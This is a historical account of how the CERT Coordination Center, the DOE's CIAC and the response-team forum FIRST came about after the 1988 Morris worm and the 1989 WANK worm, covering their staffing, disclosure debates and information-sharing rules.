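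DARPA almost certainly announced the center on 6 December 1988, though copies of the announcement have different dates. The copy in Phrack, an online hacker magazine, has that date and a Defense Department release number, 597-88. Claims Journal and Slayton and Clarke also use that date, and Pethia remembered the center's first emergency call as coming on the night of the announcement. Another copy, which someone at the SEI posted to a security newsgroup in October 1989, is dated 13 December. It lacks a sentence about new kinds of vulnerabilities that Claims Journal quotes from the original, so it may be a revised version.

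Other documents date the center to November. GAO wrote that DARPA established it in the middle of the month, and the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) also dated its start to November 1988. The dates differ because DARPA and the SEI agreed on the center in mid-November and announced it on 6 December, 34 days after the worm appeared.

### What was proposed and what DARPA built

Seven months after the worm, DARPA's center resembled the three plans in some ways but was smaller and had less power.

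| | Meeting of 8 November | DARPA memorandum | After-action report | Center described by GAO in June 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In charge | NIST and the NSA | Senior officers and officials | NCSC and NIST, with help from DARPA | SEI, with DARPA's money |
| Users | Government and private networks | Defense and research communities, starting with the Internet | The nation, mainly unclassified systems | Research users of the Internet |
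| Experts | People lined up in advance | Associates, chosen each year as an honor | Contacts in industry and universities | More than 100 specialists on call |
| Staff | 24-hour service, by beeper if necessary | A small core staff | Staffed day and night | Five people at the coordination center |
| Authority | Not specified | From the Executive Group | Access to senior decision makers | None; it could only recommend |

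The center kept the memorandum's most important idea, relying on outside experts. In early 1989 the SEI described the center's purpose as adding to the ways "informally organized experts" already dealt with emergencies, and DeHart (1989) repeated that description to Unix users in June. This was close to what the participants at the NCSC meeting had asked for. But DARPA left out the Executive Group, and neither its announcement nor GAO's description mentions yearly appointments or honors. The specialists had agreed to help with problems in their field as they came up, which was simpler to arrange than a formal selection.

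The center's functions also changed a little. DARPA told GAO that the center would coordinate the response to emergencies, including rumors of attacks, and encourage prevention, two tasks that came from the memorandum. DARPA had added a third, handling information about vulnerabilities and their fixes, which gave the center work even when nobody was attacking the network. Scherlis and Squires had not listed this as a separate function, but the after-action team had included vulnerabilities in its plan.

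By June 1989, NIST and the NCSC each had an emergency channel, though it used computer systems instead of the recommended telephone recorders. People could use these systems for messages if the Internet's mail failed. Nobody seems to have acted on the request for legal protection. Neither the after-action report nor DARPA's announcement dealt with the liability of a person who wrote a faulty fix.

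Without the Executive Group, the center could not order a site to install a patch or a vendor to write one. Its staff told GAO that they would have to earn credibility before people followed their advice. DARPA expected to pay for the center until users recognized its value and other money became available, probably in three to five years. This was a modest basis for an organization meant to serve the whole research Internet, but it let the center start before anyone had settled who was in charge of Internet security.

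### The national center that never opened

The Defense Department had not dropped its larger plan when DARPA announced the SEI center. A stamp from the Secretary's office on the after-action package appears to read 5 December, the day before the announcement. The package contained a draft press release that proposed a national center and described the SEI center as a prototype for broader systems that the NCSC and NIST would develop. On 12 December, almost a week after DARPA announced the smaller center, Deputy Secretary William Taft still wanted the department's chief spokesman to look over the draft.

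DARPA's announcement also called the SEI center a prototype, but for "similar operations in other computer communities". The after-action team had wanted to build the prototype into one large center. DARPA expected other communities to set up their own centers based on it, with the NCSC and NIST coordinating the work. The two plans could have been combined, with a national center coordinating the others, but only DARPA's went ahead.

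In early 1989, the center and NIST held working sessions with several government agencies to form what the Software Engineering Institute called "a federation of cooperating organizations". NIST also held meetings to develop a model for agencies setting up their own response centers. The Department of Energy started one at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in February. The NCSC was preparing reports on viruses and on security for system managers. GAO listed these activities in its June report on what agencies had done since the worm, but it did not list a national center.

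It is unclear when the Defense Department gave up the plan, or whether anyone formally decided to. The legal division between NIST and the NSA must have made a joint center harder to organize, and the after-action report included no budget for one. The SEI center also made the need less urgent, because researchers now had somewhere to report problems. DARPA itself had reasoned that each kind of computer and network needed different experts, which favored a separate team for each community over a single center.

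GAO supported the new response centers but did not think they were enough. A House subcommittee had asked GAO for a report in October 1988, before the worm, and the two later agreed that it would cover the incident. GAO argued that many of the weaknesses the worm had exposed could not be corrected by any one agency or site. It recommended that the President's science adviser coordinate the creation of an interagency group to act as a "security focal point". The group would be made up of the agencies that funded the Internet's research networks.

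The group would have set security policy for the whole Internet, including how to handle fixes for software flaws, rather than serve as another emergency center. It would also have involved users and vendors, and kept the new response teams from duplicating one another's work. GAO wanted it to become a permanent part of the management of the National Research Network, the faster network that the government planned to build on the Internet.

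GAO dated the report 12 June 1989 and released it to the public on 20 July, at a hearing of the subcommittee that had requested it. The Los Angeles Times covered the release in *Computer Network Seen as Still Vulnerable to Viruses*. The White House science office did not intend to follow the recommendation, and said any action it took would depend on a bill to create a national research and education network. Congress had not yet acted on the bill, and GAO closed the recommendation as "not implemented". The government had now turned down both a national center to handle emergencies and a central group to make policy.

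NIST still had a coordinating role. Dennis Steinauer, one of the three people it sent to the meeting of 8 November, later ran the secretariat of FIRST from his office at NIST. But he served a group of independent teams rather than running a national command center.

The after-action team had wanted one response center, but the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) described three, including DARPA's. The Energy Department's center at Livermore served more than 100,000 computers at over 70 sites and handled both classified and unclassified systems. The Defense Communications Agency, whose general had been on the after-action team, set up the third at SRI after DARPA's center opened, because users of the military network MILNET had no central source of security fixes. None of the three had yet faced an emergency as large as the worm.

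## How the center worked and why one center was not enough

The CERT Coordination Center got its first call on 6 December 1988, the night DARPA announced it. Slayton and Clarke report that Pethia, the center's head, took the rest of that week to find four SEI colleagues who could give it part of their time. DARPA had overstated the staffing in a question-and-answer sheet for reporters, which said the SEI already had a staff in place, though "details are still being worked out". Phreak_Accident (1990) later reprinted the sheet in *Phrack World News*, a column in Phrack.

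### The first staff

The staff watched the phones and email in shifts, day and night. Other SEI employees and outside experts, who kept more regular hours, did much of the technical analysis. Mark Zajicek was one of the staff with no background in computer security. He had studied electrical engineering and bioengineering, and happened to be working for Pethia when the center opened. He answered calls, wrote down the details and passed them to someone who understood the problem. Pethia's administrative assistant, Georgia Killcrece, heard about the arrangement, said "hell, I can do that", and joined too. She later became a leader in helping other organizations set up teams.

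Their inexperience was probably less of a handicap than it sounds, because the center could call on outside experts. A late-1990s handbook for response teams still ranked technical experience well below the ability to follow procedures and deal professionally with callers. But the center also needed people who could judge a technical report for themselves. Kenneth van Wyk, who joined in June 1989, had dealt with hackers and viruses at Lehigh University's computing center and started a mailing list on computer viruses. Spafford, an active member of the list, helped recruit him.

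Slayton and Clarke argue that the center depended on trust in a new institution rather than trust between individuals, since most of its staff were outsiders to the "old boy network". This is true of the hotline, where callers could not know who would pick up, but less true of the experts behind it, whom the staff had to win over in person. On the evening of 14 June 1989, the staff held a two-hour session for Unix users at a Baltimore hotel, where DeHart invited comments on the idea of "CERT Associates", technical experts who would volunteer to help when problems occurred. Scherlis and Squires had used the same title in their memorandum.

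### When a site reported a break-in

Pethia told a Senate subcommittee in 1996 that the center had responded to 132 reported incidents in 1989, its first full year, or two or three a week. A report usually began with a call to the hotline or a message to the center's mailbox. The staff first had to verify whom they were dealing with, because an intruder might call to find out how much the defenders knew. The MIT programmers had met the same suspicion when they called Berkeley during the worm.

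The staff also had to keep what they heard confidential. Pethia told the subcommittee that organizations often refused to discuss attacks for fear of losing their customers' trust. Universities in 1989 had less reason to worry about customers, but a laboratory with government contracts presumably had similar concerns.

The staff then worked with the outside experts to judge how serious the problem was. They helped the site find and close the hole the intruder had used, and contacted other sites the intruder might have reached. Intruders often used one computer to attack the next, so the staff could discover several victims from a single report. *CERT* (1990), an article in the Software Engineering Institute's magazine, reported that the center had sometimes told sites about intrusions before their own administrators had noticed them. By then the center and its partners had more than 600 contacts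 in industry, government and research.

According to the article, most of the incidents came from lax password policies and from sites failing to apply fixes that were already available. The advice was often the same, which helps explain how a small staff with mixed backgrounds could cope.

Available fixes did not always prevent break-ins. In October 1988, Berkeley sent out a patch for a flaw in ftpd, the program that transferred files between Internet sites. In November and December, intruders used the flaw to enter computers at several sites, including Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Mitre Corporation, a research contractor. Mitre's managers had patched many of their machines, but not the one the intruders entered. Livermore had patched its computers that ran Berkeley Unix, but the manufacturer of its other machines had not yet supplied a fix, and the laboratory lacked the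 source code to write its own. GAO found that the intruders had added accounts and altered system routines so that they could return after someone closed the original hole.

### When someone reported a flaw

The center issued its first advisory in 1988, about ftpd, and no others that year. An advisory is a response team's public notice describing a weakness or an attack and explaining how to deal with it. The center issued seven more in 1989, so most of that year's 132 incidents did not lead to a public warning.

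Reports of new flaws required more secrecy than reports of break-ins, because a description of a flaw could show people how to exploit it. The staff checked where a report came from, then took the problem to the manufacturer in confidence. J. Paul Holbrook of the center's staff explained this step to Unix programmers in early October 1989. During a discussion of renewed trouble with sendmail and ftpd flaws, one of them had asked what to do about a security hole in a vendor's product.

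Holbrook (1989) wrote in *CERT can help with security issues* that the center had contacts among the technical people who fixed problems and among the marketing staff and managers who decided which problems to fix. Vendors responded well, Holbrook said, "if you talk to the right people", but an ordinary customer could hardly have known who those people were. Holbrook still encouraged customers to complain to the vendor directly, and warned that the center could not "work miracles", because repairing a large system and distributing the repair were both major undertakings.

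The center then waited for a fix or a workaround, a temporary way to avoid the danger without repairing the program. Unless the threat was serious, it disclosed nothing publicly until it had one of these and instructions for installing it. The staff drafted an advisory, had it reviewed and sent the final text to the whole Internet community.

### Complaints about secrecy

Some early criticism was mostly mockery. In May 1990, Phreak_Accident wrote that some people called the center "Internet Police" and others called it "just stupid", and objected to it mainly because the government paid for it. The same column reprinted a letter in which Pethia apologized to someone whose request for information he had found while going through old correspondence, and which the center had apparently never answered.

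The more serious complaint was that the center told people too little, too late. The fullest surviving arguments come from Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws, in the spring of 1994. By then the center had followed much the same policy for years. Perry Metzger, a system manager, was unhappy with how the center had dealt with him during an incident that had not affected his own site. Spafford (1994), in *Re: FIRST and CERT*, agreed with him and said that the center's disclosure policy had turned it largely into a "help clean up after the fact" organization. Spafford added that the center had often failed to share such information even with other response teams, who were supposed to be its partners.

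Paul Vixie, a programmer whose software had been the subject of the center's latest major warning, defended the policy. In his account, an intruder usually found a hole and many others used it before anyone told the center. The center then told the vendors, some of whom wrote a patch while others ignored the problem. Finally, it announced the hole without giving details, and the remaining intruders worked out how to use it before most defenders understood it. In *Re: Pro Disclosure*, Vixie (1994) wished that defenders could learn the details sooner, but saw no way to tell enough of them without also telling the intruders.

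His argument is weaker if many intruders are already using a hole by the time the center hears of it. Secrecy then protects sites only from intruders who don't yet know about the hole, and a competent manager who could have closed it stays exposed. The ftpd break-ins, however, support Vixie's view. Berkeley had published its fix openly, and the sites that suffered included one whose manufacturer was slower to provide a fix. Early disclosure would have helped managers who had source code and the skill to use it, but it would have put everyone who had to wait for a vendor at greater risk.

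Spafford also listed reasons why response teams could not do much better. They had little money and too much work. Teams outside the manufacturers usually had no source code, and often lacked the systems they needed for testing a fix. So when the center told a caller that it couldn't say whether a machine was vulnerable, it might not have known. A team could be sued if its advice caused damage. Many of the administrators reading its announcements had less than a year's experience with Unix and needed instructions they could follow without help.

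Brunson, a system manager at Florida State University who signed himself "A Satisfied CERT Customer", blamed the vendors. He wrote that one still shipped machines with a "+" in the file of trusted hosts, which made them trust every other computer. He was writing more than five years after the Morris worm exploited trusted hosts.

### The case for many teams

DARPA had always expected other computer communities to set up their own teams. According to the sheet for reporters, each team would serve "only a particular community". The center at the SEI was for researchers on the Internet and for versions of Unix derived from Berkeley's.

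Pethia and van Wyk developed the argument in a 1990 paper. They reasoned that communities differ in their rules and culture, and that machines differ in their technology. A response team can therefore have a user constituency, such as the staff of one government department, or a technology constituency, such as everyone who runs a certain operating system.

The communities differed in their rules and culture. DARPA described the special challenge of the research community as improving security without inhibiting innovation, and researchers would have resisted advice that closed off their machines. The Energy Department had separate orders for classified and unclassified computing, and its laboratories had to follow them whatever a center in Pittsburgh recommended. Pethia told the Senate subcommittee that a solution had to be one the community could effectively adopt.

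Differences in technology mattered because the Unix experts who had stopped the Morris worm would have been much less useful against an attack on a system they had never studied.

These two reasons imply different sets of teams, one per organization because of culture and rules and one per type of machine because of technology. A physicist's computer at an Energy Department laboratory belonged to the department's constituency, but it might run the same software as thousands of machines elsewhere and share a network with scientists at other agencies. An attack on it could concern three or four teams at once. The single national center that the Defense Department planned would have avoided some of this overlap, but it would still have needed experts on every system. With many teams, people had to find out who else was working on the same problem, and in early 1989 they had no settled way to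 do so.

### The first other teams

The Energy Department named its team at Livermore the Computer Incident Advisory Capability, or CIAC. Science & Technology Review (1998), Livermore's own magazine, called it the oldest response team funded by a federal civilian agency. CIAC was even smaller than the center at the SEI. An early CIAC description listed two full-time members and one part-time member, with plans for four full-time by October 1989.

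CIAC served the department's sites at any hour, free unless a team member had to travel. Schultz (1990), who led the team, reports in *DOE's Computer Incident Advisory Capability (CIAC)* that by September 1990 it had helped more than 70 sites on over 300 occasions and sent out over 40 bulletins. It had also taught a two-day workshop 12 times. The workshop ended with a simulation in which participants played a system manager fending off hackers.

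CIAC's work supports the argument from technology. Nearly 40 percent of its dealings with sites involved viruses, many of them on personal computers, which spread when people shared disks or ran infected software that a vendor had brought for a demonstration. The center at the SEI ran a mailing list on such viruses, but it dealt mainly with Unix. Schultz also complained that the department's security orders were too vague for people to know what they had to do, a problem that an outside team could hardly have solved.

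CIAC's resources did not match its duties. *The Computer Incident Advisory Capability (CIAC) after one year*, a Livermore conference paper from May 1990, reported that the funding situation had a major effect on the team's procedures and capabilities. It called for realistic expectations and a team kept as "apolitical as possible". By that autumn, three separate Department of Energy offices sponsored CIAC, which may have been one reason for the advice.

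NASA and several military organizations also quickly set up their own incident response capabilities. The MILNET security center at SRI grew out of an information center whose original job, the National Research Council noted, did not include handling security problems.

The center at the SEI encouraged all this, partly by telling others how it worked. In the summer of 1989, with NIST's help, it held the first in a series of invitational workshops on incident response, and 79 people registered. They came from military, intelligence and law enforcement agencies, research organizations, and companies ranging from IBM and AT&T to the young security firm Trusted Information Systems. The group was broader than the one that reviewed the Morris worm in November 1988, whose attendance list included no computer manufacturers, but it was almost entirely American. Some Canadian officials took part in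 the early workshops, but Slayton and Clarke found no participants from France until 1990 or from Britain until 1991.

### A Christmas worm on another network

The next large attack came on a network that most of the people who had fought the Morris worm did not use. Many physicists and space scientists worked on VAX computers from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), running DEC's VMS operating system. These machines communicated through DECnet, a set of protocols separate from the Internet's TCP/IP. NASA's Space Physics Analysis Network (SPAN) connected more than 2,800 computers through DECnet. With HEPnet, a network for high-energy physics, and several others, it formed a "DECnet Internet" of about 12,000 machines.

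A worm had already crossed this network on 22 December 1988, sixteen days after DARPA announced its center. An unknown person released it from a university in Switzerland to send users a cheerful message from "Father Christmas" on Christmas Eve. John McMahon, a system manager at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, noticed it within about ten minutes. *The "Father Christmas Worm"* (Green and Sisson, 1989) estimated that the worm copied itself to about 6,000 computers. Outside the Swiss university's own network, only 79 were known to have run it in the first eight hours.

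The worm got in mainly through a DECnet feature called TASK Object 0, which let one computer run commands on another. Sites that followed SPAN's security guidelines had turned this feature off, so the worm reached their machines but could not start. It also tried an account whose name and password were both "DECNET", a combination DEC strongly discouraged in its manuals. People at SPAN, HEPnet and the San Diego Supercomputer Center, among others, sent out instructions for stopping the worm, and it had practically disappeared by the end of the next day.

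When Green and Sisson's team checked the 79 computers several days later, more than three-quarters still had TASK Object 0 open. The object was convenient for sharing printers and other equipment, so just telling people to delete it was not a permanent solution. The team wrote new guidelines with alternatives, and the major DECnet networks began naming security contacts and working out their responsibilities. This work started months before the summer 1989 workshop, so DECnet's managers were already aware of the problem by then.

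### The WANK worm

On 16 October 1989, SPAN's network control told the center at the SEI that a worm was attacking VMS machines on SPAN. Where the worm had enough privileges, it replaced the login announcement with a banner reading "Worms Against Nuclear Killers", and people called it the WANK worm after the initials. Below the banner was the line "You talk of times of peace for all, and then prepare for war." People later suspected that the worm came from Australia.

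The worm picked computers at random, collected their users' names, and looked for accounts whose password was blank or the same as the account name, preferring those with special privileges. It could also copy itself through the default DECnet account, which many machines provided for visitors without their own login, and start the copy with TASK Object 0 or a similar feature.

Once it was running, the worm changed passwords and reported its success to an account on SPAN. It used VMS's telephone program to ring users on other machines and show them strange sayings, like those in a fortune cookie. It also altered the login procedure so that users saw the computer report, file by file, that it was deleting everything they had, although the files were still there. Other changes did more harm. The worm tried to open an account called FIELD with full privileges and a known password. It also added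 code to command files to reopen the account whenever a privileged user ran one of them, so killing the worm did not make a machine safe.

The center at the SEI specialized in Berkeley Unix, and this worm could not run on Unix or travel over TCP/IP. The center still issued an advisory, the only one of its first eight that dealt with VMS and DECnet. The technical analysis in CERT (1989) came from Kevin Oberman, an engineer at Livermore, who admitted to working "with more haste than I care for". DARPA had designed the center to find outside experts and spread their results in this way. But SPAN's managers and DEC's customers would have been more likely to look for help among people who knew their machines.

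Oberman included a short program to block the worm. Each copy of the worm looked for a process whose name began with "NETW_" and quit if it found one, so he had the computer run a harmless process called NETW_BLOCK. Unlike Morris, the WANK worm's author had apparently not prepared for this kind of defense. But CERT warned that a modified worm could evade the block, and that people had already mailed around many copies of the original.

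### Several analyses of the same worm

Computer scientists at different sites analyzed the worm independently, and each made small errors. Slayton and Clarke report that these errors obscured the fact that they were all dealing with the same program. They draw on Longstaff and Schultz (1993), a study co-written by CIAC's leader. *Beyond preliminary analysis of the WANK and OILZ worms* concluded that sites could have responded faster if they had had a way to share information "among trusted individuals".

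Four days after the first alarm, the Energy Department's team, CIAC, sent out *Tools available to check the spread of the "WANK" Worm* (1989). The notice corrected some of the errors, both in CIAC's own earlier notice and in reports from elsewhere.

| Early report | Correction on 20 October | Likely effect of the error |
|---|---|---|
| The worm sent its messages to an account called GEMTOP | The account was GEMPAK | Managers searched for the wrong name |
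| The worm created a file called W.COM | It used names such as C12345.COM | Managers planted a blank W.COM to block the worm, which did not work |
| The worm deleted large numbers of files | It only pretended to | Managers thought they had lost data |

Even after the second correction, instructions from SPAN's security manager further down in the notice still listed W.COM among the worm's files.

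These small mistakes mattered because the worm itself varied. It modified itself as it spread, and McMahon, who compared copies from several infected sites, saw signs of three different starting versions. Oberman had warned that some versions might send their messages to a different address. A manager who found GEMPAK where a notice said GEMTOP therefore could not tell whether the notice contained a mistake or the machine had another version of the worm. Only someone with copies from many sites could tell which, and a site that kept its copy to itself made this harder.

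Still, the teams shared information. SPAN alerted the SEI center on the first day. The center and CIAC both published Oberman's analysis, and by 20 October CIAC was also distributing McMahon's findings and a program he had written to kill the worm. Most of the exchange seems to have depended on personal contacts, as it had during the Morris worm, and nobody was responsible for getting corrections to everyone who had received the error. In its history, FIRST attributes the teams' early difficulties to differences in language, time zone and international conventions. This probably reflects later experience, since nearly all the teams of 1989 were American. Their differences in purpose, funding and reporting requirements, which FIRST also mentions, better explain the difficulties that year.

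### Why the holes were still open

CIAC counted about 60 to 70 infected systems by 20 October, mostly outside the Energy Department, and thought the spread was slowing. Many more machines had come under attack. SPAN's security manager said a computer was immune if its manager had protected TASK Object 0 and the default DECnet account, and if no user's password was the same as the account name. All three weaknesses were well known. The Father Christmas worm had used TASK Object 0 ten months earlier, and it had started from a Swiss account whose password was the account name.

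DEC had a fix for the default account, but it came with version 5.2 of VMS. Sites with older versions had to copy it from someone else, use a substitute program from Livermore or change the settings by hand. Closing TASK Object 0 stopped users from running many of their own procedures over the network, and CIAC had heard that DEC's new window system might need the object. One of the two recommended methods for closing it had to be repeated every time the network restarted, so some managers may have closed the hole after Christmas and reopened it without knowing.

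Unix sites had similar difficulties. GAO found that some managers hesitated to install new system versions because they might contain new errors, and that others had no maintenance contract and would have had to pay for them. A few sites did not know who their system managers were, so nobody could be sure a fix had reached the right person.

Better coordination between teams would have saved time in October 1989 but would not have overcome these obstacles. SPAN had already sent warnings and written guidelines, and its most careful sites were safe before the worm appeared. The response teams could reach the other sites more effectively if they gave consistent advice, but no team could make a manager follow it.

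The trouble continued into November, when a related worm called OILZ also attacked DECnet machines. Schultz described the episode as a five-week attack, which probably covers both worms. CIAC analyzed the program, wrote scripts to remove it and helped sites recover, and relatively few of the Energy Department's computers were affected. Many of the same people were soon discussing a more permanent arrangement. *The computer emergency response team system (CERT-System)* (1991), a Livermore paper by a member of the resulting affiliation, dates its formation to after the two worms, when eleven teams signed a charter.

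## How eleven response teams formed FIRST

The eleven teams called their affiliation the CERT-System. Each already had its own users, budget and superiors, and most belonged to US government agencies that could not give one another orders, so they could cooperate only under rules that every team accepted.

### When the teams came together

In June 1990, NIST and the CERT Coordination Center held a second workshop on incident response. The speakers on one panel, "Developing the Response Team Network", were Steinauer of NIST, Pethia of the center, Ronald Hysert of the Canadian System Security Centre, and Christopher Harvey, from the French part of the SPAN network. *State of the Practice of Computer Security Incident Response Teams (CSIRTs)* (Killcrece, Kossakowski and colleagues, 2003) reports that further discussions brought FIRST's eleven founders together in November 1990. Two of the survey's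 four authors, Killcrece and Zajicek, had answered the center's telephones in its early days.

One account describes the response to the WANK worm as a successful collaboration that led to talks about a permanent network. FIRST's own history describes the worm as the incident that showed how badly the teams needed better coordination. Both accounts are plausible, since the teams did exchange their findings but might not have managed as well the next time.

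November 1990 is the best date for the founding, although the charter was still under review that month. *Establishing a Computer Security Incident Response Capability (CSIRC)* (Wack, 1991), a NIST guide for agencies that wanted their own teams, cites a "CERT System Operational Framework" that NIST issued in 1990, so the charter was probably complete, at least as a draft, by the end of that year. It is unclear when representatives of the eleven teams signed it.

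The change of name to FIRST most likely happened in the autumn of 1991, although Slayton and Clarke put it in 1992. In October 1991 a member at Livermore still used the old name in *The computer emergency response team system (CERT-System)*. NIST was using the new one by the next month, when Wack's guide came out with an appendix on the "Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams". NIST used it again the following February in *Establishing a Computer Security Incident Response Capability* (1992), a short bulletin that recommended the guide.

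The earliest surviving full set of rules under the new name is FIRST's *Operational Framework* (1992), dated 11 September, which may explain why the renaming has the later date. Some of the text is probably older, because its list of initial members still includes the Defense Communications Agency, which had become the Defense Information Systems Agency in 1991. The framework is good evidence of the rules the members had settled on after two years, but the 1990 charter may have differed in places.

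The press announcement came last, on 19 March 1993. The headline of NIST's release, *Response Group Formed to Handle International Computer and Network Security Problems* (1993), made FIRST sound new, but the group was more than two years old and had doubled in size.

### Why the old name had to go

Many people took the name "CERT-System" to mean a system with the CERT Coordination Center in the middle, according to Slayton and Clarke, who draw on an interview with van Wyk of the center's staff. A team run by the Navy or by French scientists did not want to look like a branch of an institute in Pittsburgh, and the center had no authority over the other teams.

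The old name, CERT-System, would also be odd for one largely American group if other countries and regions developed their own CERT systems, as many responders expected. Two of the four speakers at the 1990 panel had presented Canadian and European views of the idea. "CERT" wasn't the usual name for a response team either. NIST called its own team a Computer Security Resource and Response Center, and Wack preferred "Computer Security Incident Response Capability".

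The word "forum" implied only that the teams would meet and talk, which was closer to what they had agreed to do than "system" was.

### The eleven founders

The framework names eleven initial members, and Killcrece and colleagues give the same list:

- the Air Force, Army and Navy teams, and the Defense Communications Agency's team for the Defense Data Network, which included MILNET
- three NASA teams, at the Goddard Space Flight Center, the Ames Research Center and SPAN
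- the Energy Department's CIAC, at Livermore
- NIST's Computer Security Resource and Response Center
- the CERT Coordination Center
- SPAN-France

Ten of the eleven teams depended on the US government for money. Nine were US government teams, and DARPA funded the tenth, the CERT Coordination Center.

The eleventh team, SPAN-France, came in through a NASA network. Killcrece and colleagues call it the first European response team. They explain that SPAN had traditionally been one of NASA's networks, so people there saw the need for a team earlier than other Europeans did, especially after the WANK and OILZ worms. At its founding, the CERT-System, which the 1991 Livermore paper described as "an international affiliation", was international only because of SPAN-France.

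Recent experience seems to have mattered a good deal. All three teams that had worked together on the WANK worm were founders of FIRST. Neither DEC nor any company that sold Unix was a founder.

Pethia and van Wyk mentioned private firms in their 1990 paper on international cooperation, although none appears on the list of initial members. They were most likely describing the wider group of people involved. Companies had attended the first workshop in 1989, and the rules also provided for "liaisons", people or organizations that had a legitimate interest in the forum but were not response teams. The framework's introduction similarly says the teams represent government, law enforcement, academia and the private sector, yet none of the eleven initial members was a police force or a company. Such lists probably described whom the founders hoped to include. By February 1992, according to NIST,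 industry and academia were taking part alongside several US agencies.

### Paying and staying

The framework sets out the rules without reasons, so we have to infer the reasons from the problems the teams had already faced.

Membership was voluntary and free, and each participant covered its own expenses. A shared budget would have forced the Defense Department, NASA, the Energy Department and the Commerce Department to agree on what each should pay, and a single sponsor might have expected to be in charge. The forum could start without a budget, unlike the Defense Department's plan for a national center, which had stalled without one. The steering committee or the secretariat could accept outside money.

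The arrangement favored teams with generous employers. FIRST expected members to send a representative to a general meeting every year, which would have been harder for a small team with little money for travel than for the Air Force.

A member could resign at any time. The steering committee could also vote to expel a member for breaking the rules, for "lack of cooperation" or for failing to contribute, after two members had proposed it in writing and the accused team had had a chance to reply. The framework made sharing safer, but it did not require a member to share any particular piece of information. When Spafford complained in 1994 about the CERT Coordination Center's secrecy toward other teams, his university, Purdue, already had a team in FIRST.

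### Getting in

To avoid the doubts about identity that arose during the Morris worm, the founders required each new team to get a nomination from an existing member. The new team also had to describe its constituency, name a contact person, and explain why it wanted to join and what FIRST would gain.

A team that knew no existing members could still apply. According to Wack, information about the team went to the members, any of whom could nominate it. The steering committee then reviewed what the team had provided and voted, and if the vote succeeded, the secretariat wrote to tell the team.

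In practice, personal acquaintance mattered a great deal. Klaus-Peter Kossakowski, who helped set up a team for Germany's research network, met Barbara Fraser of the CERT Coordination Center at an Internet standards meeting in Amsterdam in July 1993 and got to know her better at FIRST's meeting in St. Louis a month later. Fraser soon "vouched for" the German team, as Kossakowski put it to Slayton and Clarke, and helped it become a member. Slayton and Clarke see the nomination rule as a first step toward formal accreditation, because existing members could no longer count on knowing every newcomer. The rule still depended on at least one member knowing the newcomer fairly well.

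A nominee also needed approval from two-thirds of the whole steering committee, and absent members counted as votes against. The first committee had one representative from each founding team, so a new member needed eight votes out of eleven, and any four teams had a veto. The four military teams could have kept out a newcomer, and so could NASA's three teams together with SPAN-France. The nine US government teams had enough votes to admit a member even if the other two teams objected.

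After the first general meeting, the committee was to shrink to ten elected people, seven of whom would have to approve a newcomer. Most other business required only six members present and two-thirds of them in favor, so four people could settle a routine question. The founders clearly considered admitting the wrong team a more serious mistake than most others they could make.

Under FIRST's 1992 rules, nobody had to visit a new team or test whether it kept information secure. By 2009, FIRST normally required two members to nominate an applicant, and at least one of them had to visit it. New members also had to pay a fee.

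### Controlling information

The team that supplied a piece of information decided who else could see it. Other members had to follow its restrictions, and only the original source could relax them. If the source gave no instructions, the recipients could not pass the information on.

When people argued over whether to publish the decompiled Morris worm, nobody had the authority to decide. The forum's rule gave that authority to whoever supplied the information. It also made it safer for members to share reports from their own users. A laboratory that had told CIAC about a break-in in confidence could easily have objected if the details reached a dozen other organizations, and then not reported the next one.

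The default mattered because people forget to attach instructions, especially in an emergency. If members had been free to pass on any message that came without instructions, one hurried message could have exposed a victim or an unrepaired flaw. Under a separate clause, members had no right to secrets that another member had obtained under a nondisclosure agreement, for example from a manufacturer.

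The rule may also have made it easier to send corrections, which had been a problem with the WANK worm. If recipients can't forward a notice without asking, its author should know who needs a correction. The framework does not mention this advantage, and it would have disappeared once the author allowed general distribution.

Each team's first responsibility was to its own constituents, the users its employer paid it to protect. That duty could conflict with keeping a new flaw quiet until every member was ready. The framework asked members to send notices to FIRST before releasing them to the public "where possible and appropriate", but a team that had to act sooner could do so, even through the press if that was the only way to reach its users. A team could not speak for other members, and only the steering committee could authorize someone to speak for FIRST.

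These two rules could conflict. Suppose a team learned from another member that its own users were in danger, but was not allowed to tell them. On a careful reading of the framework, the team needed permission to warn them, because the clause on restrictions makes no exception for emergencies. The framework also says that a team is responsible to its constituents first "in all situations", but that sentence is in a clause about public releases and seems to cover only what a team does with its own information. A team that ignored the restriction would probably have helped its users that time, but received much less information from other members afterwards.

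### How a warning would travel

Suppose in late 1992 an Energy Department laboratory tells CIAC that an intruder has broken in through an unknown flaw in VMS. CIAC can immediately warn the department's other sites without asking anyone in FIRST, because those sites are its constituents.

CIAC thinks NASA's machines may be in danger too, so it sends a description of the flaw to Goddard's response team. It leaves out the laboratory's name and says that only the team may read the message. The team uses the description to search Goddard's computers and finds the same intruder on two of them. It wants to warn every system manager at the center, but CIAC's restriction doesn't allow it, so the team calls CIAC to ask for permission.

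CIAC agrees that Goddard can tell the managers which setting to change, but not how the flaw works. A manager mentions the warning to a colleague at NASA Ames, and the response team there asks Goddard for the full description. Goddard has to refuse, even though both teams belong to NASA, and refers Ames to CIAC. Goddard would have to do the same if CIAC had forgotten to attach instructions about sharing the description.

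Goddard may share what it found on its own two machines, as long as it does not reveal CIAC's description. It sends these findings to CIAC and Ames and allows both to pass them on. Meanwhile, DEC gives CIAC the details of a repair under a nondisclosure agreement. Goddard is not entitled to see them, so it must either wait for DEC to release the repair or make its own agreement with DEC.

When the repair is ready, CIAC sends its public notice to FIRST members a little before releasing it to everyone else, and members whose constituents use VMS post it for them. Pethia told the Senate subcommittee about this kind of cross-posting in 1996. If a reporter calls Goddard, the staff can talk about Goddard's computers but can't speak for CIAC or FIRST.

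The process requires at least two extra calls to CIAC, which could delay a warning by hours if they had to be made at night. Without the restriction, Goddard could have warned its managers at once. But CIAC might have hesitated to send the description, because it had promised the laboratory confidentiality and could not control what NASA did with the information.

### A forum without a legal existence

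FIRST had no staff of its own. Its framework described it as "not an official organization or legal entity", and people took part as employees of their own organizations.

This probably made joining easier. An agency did not need its lawyers to approve membership in a new corporation, and no one had to choose which country's laws would apply to it. Liability was also a concern. Wack's reading list includes a 1989 paper on the legal risks response centers took when they told people about software flaws, and the guide advised agencies to consult lawyers about the wording of their notices. If FIRST gave no advice in its own name, responsibility for bad advice would presumably stay with the team that gave it.

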